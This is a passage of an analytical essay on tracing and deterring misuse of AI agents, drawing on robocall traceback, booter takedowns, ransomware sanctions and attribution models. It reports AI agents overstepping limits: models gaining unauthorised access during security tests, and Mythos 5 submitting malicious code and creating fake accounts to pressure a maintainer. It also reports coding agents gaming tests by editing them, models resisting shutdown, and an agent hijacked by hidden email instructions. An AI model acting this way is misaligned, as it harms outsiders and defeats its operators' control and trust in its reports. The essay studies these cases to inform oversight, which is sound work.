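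In 2022, carriers acted after 95% of completed traces, and nearly 70% ended with the carrier warning the caller or cutting them off.

Illegal robocalls became less common. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission had run at nearly 4 million a year before the act, and by June 2025 they were down by more than 70%. Bercu put scam robocalls at about 50% below their March 2021 peak. Two months later, USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025) claimed a fall of over 80%. The smaller figure is safer because USTelecom is the trade association that leads the tracing group.

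Tracing doesn't explain all of the improvement, because carriers also began blocking suspicious calls and verifying caller numbers during those years. In 2021, one campaign selling fake car warranties placed more than 5 billion calls in three months. Its calls fell by 80% within 24 hours of the FCC telling carriers to act against them. That was incapacitation, since the callers lost access to the network before any court could have punished them. Criminal punishment was also rare. In 2024, the FCC referred only one robocall crime to federal prosecutors, according to Commsrisk, a trade news site. Bercu told Congress that most of the callers his group identifies "are not deterred by fines".

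Scammers also adapted. Fraud losses rose 25% to 30% in 2024, and Bercu attributes the increase to targeted scams, in which a live caller may pose as the victim's bank. The group traced 607 live scam calls in 2023 and over 1,400 in 2024. Other scammers hide behind shell companies, which they abandon once a trace reaches them. The group can then name the carrier's customer within days without knowing who is behind the company.

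Fewer traces now end abroad, which has helped the police. The share was about half in 2020, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, and Rupy reports that it is now below 10%. Some foreign scammers have started using equipment inside the United States that makes their calls look like ordinary mobile calls. This equipment costs more than calling over the internet, and it usually needs someone on site, whom police can arrest.

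A similar rule for AI agents would work best where companies resell access legally. If a vendor, a cloud platform and a software firm stood between the model and the final customer, and each had to name its customer within 24 hours, investigators would identify the final customer within three days. Three consecutive EU orders could take 30 days. Because AI logs contain private conversations, the law would have to permit companies to answer that quickly, and the rule should cover only the name of the next customer in the chain.

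The rule would also need a penalty for companies that don't answer. The FCC can have a carrier cut off from the American phone network. A vendor could likewise cut off a reseller that refused to name its customers, but if someone were reselling stolen keys, the vendor could only cancel each key as it found it.

The first link would still be harder to find than in the phone network. A victim's carrier always knows which company passed it the call, whereas a dating app has only an account and a network address. Until agents carry identifiers, someone has to identify the vendor to ask before any 24-hour deadline can start.

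## Turning a trace into a consequence

In April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to people suspected of paying online services to knock websites offline. They arrested four people, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). For nearly everyone the police had identified, the consequence was an email or a letter. A trace deters an operator only if he expects it to lead to something unpleasant, and it deters other people only if they hear what happened to him.

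### From a warning to an arrest

The table lists several ways a vendor, a victim or a government can respond to a trace. Throttling means slowing an agent down. Sanctions are government orders that freeze a person's assets and forbid others to do business with them. An indictment is a formal criminal charge. The times in the table are rough, and the last column is a recommendation; the law often allows an arrest on less evidence.

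| Action | Who takes it | Time after the trace | Can they undo it? | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Vendor or police | Minutes to days | Yes | Low confidence |
| Throttling | Vendor or platform | Minutes | Yes | Low confidence |
| Suspension | Vendor | Minutes to hours | Yes, except for lost business | Moderate confidence |
| Account closure | Vendor | Hours to days | Partly | High confidence about the account |
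| Civil suit | Victim or vendor | Months to years | Partly, at a cost | Moderate confidence to sue, then the court decides |
| Sanctions | Government | Months | Yes, but slowly | High confidence about the person |
| Public naming | Police or government | Days to years | No | High confidence about the person |
| Indictment | Prosecutor | Months to years | The charge can end, but the stigma may not | High confidence about the person |
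| Arrest | Police | Days to years | Only the detention | High confidence about the person |

The table follows the rule that quick, reversible steps need less evidence than lasting ones. A designer can make this more exact. Let *q* be the probability that the suspect is guilty, *G* the harm that a step prevents if he is, and *L* the loss it causes him if he isn't. The step does more good than harm on average when *q* × *G* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *L*, which means

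*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

These amounts are invented, apart from the $8,000 a day that "Daniel" took in the dating-app case.

| Step | Harm prevented if guilty | Loss if innocent | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle for a day | $6,000 | $1,000 | 14% |
| Suspend for a day | $8,000 | $12,000 | 60% |
| Name in public | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 91% |

A vendor can lower the threshold, and so act sooner, by correcting its mistakes faster. If a good appeals desk lifted mistaken suspensions within an hour, so that innocent customers lost only $500, suspension would be worthwhile at any probability above 6%.

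### When the agent's owner is innocent

A hijacked agent is a hard test for this rule. Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to answer tenants' emails. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent starts telling tenants to pay their rent into a new bank account. Every message carries the agent's genuine identifier, so when a tenant complains, the vendor finds the agency's account within minutes.

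The vendor can be highly confident that this agent sent the messages, but it has almost no evidence that the agency wanted it to. The vendor should suspend the agent anyway, because that protects the tenants whoever is to blame, and the agency loses only a day of automated replies. It can then check what the agent read before its behaviour changed, find the email, and restore the account once the agency has fixed the weakness.

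If the vendor had closed the account for good and the police had named the agency as a fraudster, the agency might have lost most of its landlords. The stranger would have lost nothing and learned that someone else takes the blame. Investigators should therefore check who controlled the agent at the time, as well as whose account it used, before any lasting step.

The agency may still be partly at fault. If it ignored a warning about hidden instructions and let the agent change payment details without a human check, the tenants might sue it for carelessness. They would need evidence of how the agency set up its agent, but they wouldn't have to show that the agency meant to steal.

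### What police action did to the market for paid attacks

The best evidence on how enforcement affects online crime comes from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic to knock it offline. A monthly subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers need little technical skill. Like a vendor's customers, they cause harm from a distance through an account with a service, but unlike a vendor, the people who run booters are offenders themselves.

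In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy servers, which booters tried to exploit, to count attacks. They modelled how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for general growth in attacks and for school holidays. They found five periods, each close to a public event, when the actual number fell well below the expected one.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
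|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man involved with the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

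Criminal sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. Attacks fell after two, but the researchers found no significant drop after others, including the prison sentence of a British booter operator in 2017. Other disruptions happened around the time of the Mirai sentence, so it may not explain the 40% fall. Because Collier and colleagues started from the drops and matched events to them, some of the matches could be coincidences.

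Takedowns worked better when they covered much of the market. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, but the third then took about 60% of the recovering market. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) used network operators' traffic data to study the same operation and also found only a temporary fall. One booter quickly continued under a new web address.

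Four years later, in December 2022, police ran a larger operation and took down 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff et al., 2025) uses several independent datasets to track the effects of this wave and a second one. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Attacks fell by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most, and part of the fall may have been the usual Christmas dip. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the wave had no clear effect on attacks.

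About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited seized sites visited more than one of them, which suggests that many customers already knew of other booters they could use. The two largest booters survived both waves but did not take over the market as the survivor had in 2018. New, smaller booters accounted for much of the recovery.

Cutting off payments may have held back more customers. Collier and colleagues describe research showing that after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, although vDOS probably remained profitable. A bank or payment service can likewise close the account of an agent's operator without waiting for a court.

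### Warnings to people who are still deciding

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried to reach customers before they bought an attack. It paid for adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters and told them the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting both at 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the British trend had a slope of 3.2 and the American one 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to about zero. Attacks on British targets began to grow again within a few months of the campaign's end.

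This is a promising result for such a cheap measure, but it comes from one country, and something else in Britain could explain it. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) later compared six European countries where seven campaigns had run with six similar countries that had none. The results were mixed, and the campaigns did not clearly reduce attacks in the short term.

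A modest effect would have been hard to detect, because people who saw the adverts launched only some of the attacks on their country. In records from one booter, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, a campaign that persuaded Dutch users to launch 20% fewer attacks would reduce attacks on the Netherlands by only about 10%.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the British adverts worked by making people weigh the risk of punishment. Many customers believed booting was harmless and practically legal, and the adverts contradicted this. A vendor's warning could similarly influence a customer who doesn't realise his agent's messages amount to harassment. The man behind "Daniel" already knows he is committing fraud, so a warning would have to convince him that he could get caught.

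### How rarely an arrest follows

Nobody has a reliable arrest rate for cybercrime as a whole, partly because many victims never report it. The April 2026 operation led to about one arrest for every 19,000 warnings, which gives a rough idea of the gap between identifying people and arresting them. Databases that police seized from booters contained about three million accounts, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026), though one person may hold several accounts and having an account doesn't prove that someone launched an attack.

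If a customer's real chance of arrest were one in 19,000, even a penalty that cost him $500,000 would have an expected cost of only about $26. At those odds, almost all deterrence would have to come from more likely consequences, such as losing an account.

Police do not always want to arrest the people they identify. Vu and colleagues explain that police tend to pursue the people who run booters and warn the customers, many of whom police believe are children. Even the cases they pursue take a long time. In October 2016 police arrested two 19-year-olds accused of running a booter called LizardStresser, and an American court sentenced one of them in March 2018.

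### Naming ransomware operators

Public naming can affect people whom police can't arrest. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, and many also threaten to publish stolen data on a "leak page". One of the most active gangs, LockBit, rented its software to other criminals. In February 2024 police took over its leak page. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* reports that they used it to announce arrests and sanctions to the gang's audience. LockBit resurfaced a week later. In May, American, British and Australian authorities named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader and imposed sanctions on him.

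The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* describes the rebuilt gang as much less sophisticated, with far less impact. The agency was judging its own operation, but *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* (2024), by the security company Intel 471, also predicted fewer LockBit victims, though it added that rival gangs had benefited. Computer Weekly reports that ransomware slowed more widely after LockBit's fall, but that in December and January, gangs listed 61% more victims than a year earlier. Khoroshev was named less than three months after the takedown, so these figures can't separate the effect of naming him from that of the takedown.

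A broader comparison looks more favourable. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues examined 12,250 victims listed by 134 gangs between 2020 and 2024, and 29 interventions, including arrests, takedowns of leak pages, and sanctions that named individuals. Of 17 gangs with an active leak page when authorities acted, seven stopped, eight continued and two returned under a new name. Those that continued usually listed fewer victims than before.

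Gangs stopped most often after losing a leak page, even though nine of the 13 experts interviewed for the study had expected such takedowns to be merely symbolic. However, 17 gangs are too few to rank the interventions, and some would have stopped anyway. The study cites an estimate that the average ransomware program in 2022 lasted only 70 days. The study also found little displacement, but it measured this by counting the gangs that changed their names and the victims of gangs that carried on. Neither count would include an affiliate who left a broken gang for a rival.

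### How attackers hide behind one another

Blaming the wrong party harms someone innocent and can encourage the guilty. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this mathematically with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and he decides whether to take it. The defender then sees evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whom to punish. She gains by punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one, so she punishes someone only when she is sure enough of their guilt.

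The defender can make three kinds of mistake: seeing an attack where there was none, missing a real one, or blaming the wrong attacker. Punishment deters an attacker only to the extent that attacking raises his chance of being punished. If the defender punishes 30% of attackers and nobody else, attacking adds 30 percentage points to the risk. If she also punishes 10% of those who did nothing, attacking adds only 20.

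Suppose two gangs, Red and Blue, leave the same ambiguous clue, and the defender punishes a gang only if she is at least 60% sure it is responsible. If both gangs are equally active, each is responsible with 50% probability, so she punishes neither. If Red becomes three times as active as Blue, the probability that Red is responsible rises to 75%. The defender now punishes Red whenever she sees the clue, and Blue can attack more because Red takes the blame. In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others therefore attack at least as much as before.

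The same logic explains whom attackers imitate. Other things being equal, they prefer to pose as someone who attacks often, whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, or who is easy to copy. Even without imitation, investigators suspect the obvious enemy. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in military networks while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

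AI vendors have so many customers that one more active scammer hardly changes the suspicion on any other customer. This effect is a bigger problem when investigators have few suspects. If a vendor blames one notorious reseller for every scam it can't explain, other scammers have a reason to buy access from that reseller.

### When better detection makes things worse

In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, if the defender correctly identifies the new culprits. But detecting more attacks without knowing who is behind them can weaken deterrence.

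In an example from the paper, with its two attackers renamed Red and Blue, the defender punishes an attacker only when she is at least 75% sure who attacked. Red and Blue have equally many opportunities, and Red attacks at 80% of them while Blue attacks at 50%. The defender misses a third of each one's attacks. The rest of Red's attacks look like Red's, but so do a third of Blue's. The remaining third of Blue's are clearly Blue's. An attack that looks like Red's therefore has a 76% probability of being Red's, which is just enough for the defender to punish Red.

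Now she buys a detector that catches all of Red's attacks, but the newly detected third look like Blue's. An attack that looks like Blue's is now only 38% likely to be Blue's, so she stops punishing Blue for it. Blue starts attacking at every opportunity, and some of those attacks look like Red's. This reduces her confidence in blaming Red to 62%, so she stops punishing Red too, and both attack whenever they can.

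Looking for certainty can also backfire. In another example, a defender facing one attacker must be 50% sure of an attack before acting. An alarm follows 75% of attacks but also sounds 25% of the time when there is no attack. The attacker settles on attacking 25% of the time, which makes an alarm exactly 50% likely to be real. Investigators then discover a conclusive clue that appears in a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the clue is now only 40% likely to be real, so the defender hesitates to act on it. The attacker then attacks more often, a third of the time.

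A vendor could make this mistake with agent identifiers or canaries. If its reviewers became used to conclusive matches, they might dismiss every case without one, and scammers who avoided a match would be safer than before. In the model, committing in advance to act on certain kinds of evidence makes every attacker attack less, or at least no more. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends committing to aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't, rather than to harsher punishment in all cases.

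Commitment also addresses a drawback of having many possible consequences. In the model, giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because she may use it where she would otherwise have used a harsher one. Similarly, a vendor that can send warnings may keep sending them to a customer whose account it should have closed. The vendor could prevent this by announcing that it will always close all of a customer's accounts after a second confirmed fraud.

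These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. Real scammers mostly have to guess, so a vendor shouldn't expect the exact numbers to apply. The model is more useful as a warning to check whether a new detection tool makes reviewers confident enough to act in more cases.

### Making the risk known

Offenders respond to the risk they believe in, which may differ greatly from the real one. Booter operators interviewed in 2014 were not worried about the police. After the seizures of 2022 and 2023, Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest on HackForums and much less belief that booting was legal. The operators of two seized booters openly gave up, and one operator called the income "risky and unsustainable". Attacks still recovered within weeks, so a change in what people say on one forum doesn't prove that fewer people offend.

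Some customers never noticed the takedowns. One account, probably a reseller's, kept automatically sending attack orders to a seized site for months. An operator whose software runs unattended could also miss a public announcement, so a vendor should warn him directly.

A vendor should also publish figures so that outsiders can judge whether its tracing works. The most useful are the median tracing time, the share of reported incidents it traced, and what it did next. It should give the time to the account and the time to the person separately, and say how many suspensions it reversed. A report might read:

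| Result for 1,000 reported incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Traced to an account within a day | 300 |
| Traced to an account within 30 days | 450 |
| Traced to a person within 90 days | 120 |
| Accounts closed | 400 |
| Mistaken suspensions reversed | 25 |

The median alone can mislead. If the vendor counted only the 450 incidents it traced, it might report a median of a few hours even though it left more than half of the cases unsolved.

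Publishing honest figures could reassure some offenders. Someone who had assumed that vendors trace 80% of incidents would feel safer after reading that they trace 45%. But a vendor that exaggerates its success will lose credibility once people get away with misuse and tell others. Vendors can publish their results and still keep the details of their detection methods secret.

### Whether misuse fell or only moved

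A vendor that looks only at its own customers can't tell whether misuse fell or moved to a competitor. Suppose that before the vendor speeds up its traces, victims report 1,000 scams a month on its service and 2,000 on all other services. Six months later, they report 600 and 2,300 a month. Scams on the vendor's service have fallen by 40%, but the total has fallen by only 100, or about 3%. If nothing else changed, 300 of the 400 scams that left the vendor's service moved to other services.

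Scams fell by 40% on the vendor's service and rose by 15% on its competitors', so comparing the two would make the result look even better. But that comparison counts each displaced scam twice, once in the vendor's drop and once in the competitors' rise. The evaluator needs a comparison group that the scammers are unlikely to move to, such as people in another language market. The evaluator also needs a total count of scams that includes those run by agents on private machines, which surveys of victims can supply.

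Several kinds of data measure an operation's effect better than one. Two weeks after the first seizures, the replacement booter sites had 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals had had. Web traffic alone would have made the operation look like a lasting success, but Vu and colleagues also had attack counts from two networks of decoy servers, from a security company and from the booters themselves, all of which showed the attacks recovering.

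To find out whether a threat deters people, a vendor could send a warning about tracing to a random half of its new customers and compare how many in each half later misuse their agents. Because the vendor would close accounts equally fast in both halves, a difference in first offences would be due to the warning. The test should run for at least six months, because the longest fall in booter attacks after any single event lasted only 13 weeks.

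## Operators and agents that faster tracing does not deter

A vendor's warning about tracing may deter someone who is about to open an account, but it has little effect on people who don't need a vendor, are protected by their government, or never intended any harm. Tracing fails to deter each of these groups for a different reason, and doing it faster usually doesn't help.

### Models on private machines

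Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. An operator who does this has no vendor account for investigators to trace. Other clues remain, such as rented servers and the accounts that receive victims' money. Acronis could still tell that one person in Taiwan was behind an operation that ran its attacks on local models.

These operators give up less capability than they used to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models have now solved AISI's hardest hacking range, a simulated network for testing attacks. If both are closed models, the gap may have widened since July.

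A lag of several months matters little to an attacker whose targets have ordinary weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers combine widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models. The weaknesses they exploit are not new, but the agents search for them faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than people do. An older model can probably find a forgotten password about as well as the latest one.

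According to the same report, the attacks are still easy to detect, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. These precautions work just as well against attackers nobody can trace.

### Whether faster tracing only moves misuse

If vendors trace agents faster, offenders may switch to open-weight models. Supporters of tracing can reply that switching takes time and money and leaves offenders with less capable models. Whether these drawbacks deter an offender probably depends on how much the offender stands to earn.

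In an invented example, a professional fraudster expects $50,000 from a scheme on a hosted model and faces a $500,000 penalty. A casual scammer expects $8,000 and faces a $50,000 penalty. On a private machine, each would earn 20% less because the model is weaker, and would spend $15,000 on hardware and setup. The chance of a penalty on a hosted model rises from 5% to 20% when tracing improves, while on a private machine it is 2%.

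| Expected profit | Hosted model, before | Hosted model, after | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional fraudster | $25,000 | −$50,000 | $15,000 |
| Casual scammer | $5,500 | −$2,000 | −$9,600 |

The professional scammer and the casual one both start with the hosted model. Once tracing improves, the professional switches away from it and the casual scammer gives up, so their victims lose $40,000 instead of $58,000. Tracing has prevented about a third of the harm, but the more dangerous offender is still active and is now harder to find.

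The result depends heavily on the cost of setting up a private machine. If that cost fell to $3,000, the casual scammer would switch too, for an expected profit of $2,400. The professional would have left the hosted model even before tracing improved. Faster tracing therefore prevents less misuse as open models become cheaper and easier to run.

Some offenders may already have switched to open models or other providers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may do this to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The NCSC's findings don't show how many have switched for that reason, because attackers may have chosen open models for their price.

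### Operators whom the police can't reach

Investigators sometimes identify the right operator but can do nothing about him. He may live in a country that won't extradite him, or work for that country's intelligence service. Identifying more of these operators therefore barely raises their chance of punishment.

Some state-backed groups still depend on a vendor. The Chinese-backed group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used a hosted model, so Anthropic could ban its accounts without any government's help. ISACA, a professional association, notes that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign and people stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. Closing the accounts therefore cut the group off from the agents that did most of its work, at least until it found another model.

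Vendors may not keep this advantage over the most capable states, which could train their own models and so have no vendor account to close. In a forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable state actors with enough money, training data and expertise would soon be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

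Naming such operators can still be useful. Sanctions can freeze money that a criminal keeps abroad, and a criminal charge makes travel risky for years. Criminals also need partners, who may avoid someone the police are watching. Banks and vendors can refuse to deal with a named operator, and identifying the operator can clear innocent suspects. Even if a state's hackers don't care about being named, their government may care if other governments respond with sanctions or retaliation.

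The case against publicly naming hackers is that one who has a state salary, legal protection at home and no plans to travel loses almost nothing. His superiors approved the attack and may have expected to be blamed. If no penalty follows, other operators learn that being identified has no consequences. Publishing the evidence may also show attackers which mistakes to avoid next time. As AI agents take over more of the work, a state needs fewer people who might fear being named in an indictment.

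The arguments for publicly naming attackers are stronger for criminals abroad than for state hackers, because criminals have to spend their money and deal with strangers. State hackers can be deterred only through their government, and a quick accusation adds little if that government expects no response. Defenders need the attackers' methods and server addresses sooner than they need a name, so investigators can share those within hours and publish the name later.

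### Careless operators and liability

A careless company is usually easy to find and sue. It never chose to cause harm, but liability can change how much care it takes. Under negligence, a company pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Suppose a firm runs a customer-retention agent that has a 4% chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm. If an employee regularly reviewed the agent's messages, the chance would fall to 1%. The review costs $2,000 a year and prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. The table shows what the firm can expect to pay each year, assuming a court would accept the review as reasonable care.

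| Rule and tracing | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, all harm traced | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Strict liability, all harm traced | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Negligence, half of harm traced | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Strict liability, half of harm traced | $2,000 | $2,500 |

Under both negligence and strict liability, the review is worthwhile for the firm if victims can always trace the harm to it. If they can trace only half of the harm, the firm gains nothing from the review under negligence and loses $500 under strict liability. The certainty of tracing therefore matters for careless operators too.

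Strict liability has other advantages. Victims don't have to prove what the firm did wrong, which is hard to do if the firm holds the logs. The firm also pays for harm that occurs despite its precautions, so it has a reason to consider whether to run the agent at all. Arbel and colleagues propose a rule closer to negligence, under which human owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted.

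The speed of the court case hardly affects these incentives. If the firm discounts future costs at 5% a year, a year's delay reduces the expected cost of skipping the review from $4,000 to about $3,800, which is still well above $2,000. But the agent may harass customers throughout that year. A fast trace is useful with careless operators mainly because it lets someone stop the agent and correct the fault.

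Anthropic had to correct such a fault in 2026. The company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

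Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it discovered the fourth, which dated from January. If someone had noticed the January case at once, the partner could have fixed the configuration and prevented any later intrusions. Anthropic could find it more than six months later only because it still had the transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, collected more widely, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since improved its containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators.

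An operator who needs to stop an agent should cut off its access instead of relying on an instruction. For example, an agent without a working payment token can't make a purchase, whatever its model produces. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the ability to halt a system depends on what the model produces, what the software permits, and who controls those permissions. It cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models resisted shutdown more often when the command was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

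### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Sometimes an agent goes beyond its instructions even though its operator is easy to identify and wants it to stop. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI was itself the operator, so it had no need to trace one. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

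The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and that Mythos 5 ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

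AISI's test also had faults. Cyber Daily, a security news site, reports that AISI accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also did not tell the models to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

Researchers at AISI later replayed the attack in a simulation with no access to the real internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started the agent at the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They also edited the summary of earlier work that the agent used as its memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

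After about four additions of information about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, this worked much better, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six. When Mythos 5 did not attack, the reasons recorded in its reasoning were mostly practical, such as being unable to create an account. This suggests that removing the means to attack would have prevented more attacks than pointing out the harm.

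The newer Claude models attacked far less, but they recognised much more often that the task might be a test of their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results it received were fabricated.

### Experiments with monitoring and punishment

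A few experiments test whether punishment or announced monitoring changes how models behave. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 tasks with no honest solution, because one test in each contradicted the specification. An agent could cheat by editing that test or by writing code that passed the test but violated the specification. In half the runs, the instructions included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change.

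Models cheated somewhat less often with the auditor notice, but the difference was not statistically significant in the planned analysis of five models. Results varied widely in later exploratory analyses that included two more models.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
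| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The two Claude models in the experiment never cheated. A threat of shutdown made no difference to the three models from the original sample that did cheat. They cheated 67% of the time with the threat and 68% without any pressure. But adding one sentence that told agents to follow the specification and report any conflicting test eliminated cheating in all 280 further runs.

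The auditor notice may have worked on two models because its wording implied that cheating was wrong, not because it implied a risk. Models' statements about punishment are also a poor guide to their behavior. When Ozer and Nti asked models earlier in the study to imagine having human impulses, DeepSeek and Qwen often said they refused to take shortcuts because they might get caught. But neither model responded to the auditor notice when given a task to finish.

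*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested actual penalties in a simulated town where ten agents could work, vote, steal and fight. All ten ran the same Grok model. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, and its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The table gives the total crimes in five runs under each rule.

| Rule | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
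|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, with proof uncertain | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, with proof certain once a crime is reported | 260 | 9 |
| Software blocks every crime | 0 | 0 |

The other agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, and fewest when proof was certain. But they filed only 11 reports in the certain-proof runs, so few of them could have received or seen a penalty. The difference may come from the rules described in their prompts, or from chance.

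Victims in that version had to walk to a police station to report a crime. When the researchers let them report from anywhere, there were fewer crimes with certain proof in four of five pairs of runs. Certain proof had no visible effect on the agents that received the penalties. Half of these agents' next offences came within one game hour of a penalty, and each agent had only one turn an hour. Anchor received nearly all the penalties, so this result mainly shows that punishment did not override one agent's instructions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues were testing a system that two of them had designed, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

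Arbel and colleagues argue that the law could still deter agents directly. They say a penalty can deter an agent that has no feelings, as long as it hinders the agent's goal and falls on the right agent. If an agent needed money and computing power for its task, for example, a fine would leave it with less of both. Anchor's case fits this argument, because its profile asked for conflict, and its recorded reasoning treated being reported as more of it. But most current agents own nothing that a court could take, and an agent that runs for an hour no longer exists when a penalty arrives ten days later.

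The experiments so far suggest that clear instructions and firm limits on what an agent can do work better than threatening the agent. The operator sets those instructions and limits, so the threat of liability should target the operator.

### What works on whom

The table compares the main types of operator, with the agent itself in the last row. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

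| Who | Certainty | Severity | Speed | Incapacitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless company | High once a victim reports, and gives it a reason to take care | Damages must exceed the cost of care | Matters mainly for stopping the agent and fixing the fault | Easy, since the company will usually cooperate |
| Fraudster on a hosted model | Rises with better tracing, less so if the access is stolen | Near zero if he loses only an account | Must beat log deletion and the next strike | Works until he gets another account |
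| Operator with a private model | Low, and vendor tracing doesn't raise it | Can be heavy, but rarely applies | Helps only with servers and payments | Depends on banks, server companies and victims' defences |
| Criminal abroad | Identification possible, arrest unlikely | Sanctions and travel risks | Matters for freezing money | Works on hosted accounts and payments |
| State-backed group | Identification possible, punishment very unlikely | Falls mainly on the government, if at all | Useful for warning other targets | Works on hosted accounts, but not on a state's own models |
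| Agent exceeding its instructions | Mixed results from announced monitoring | No effect from a shutdown threat in one experiment | Determines how long the harm continues | The most reliable measure, by removing access |
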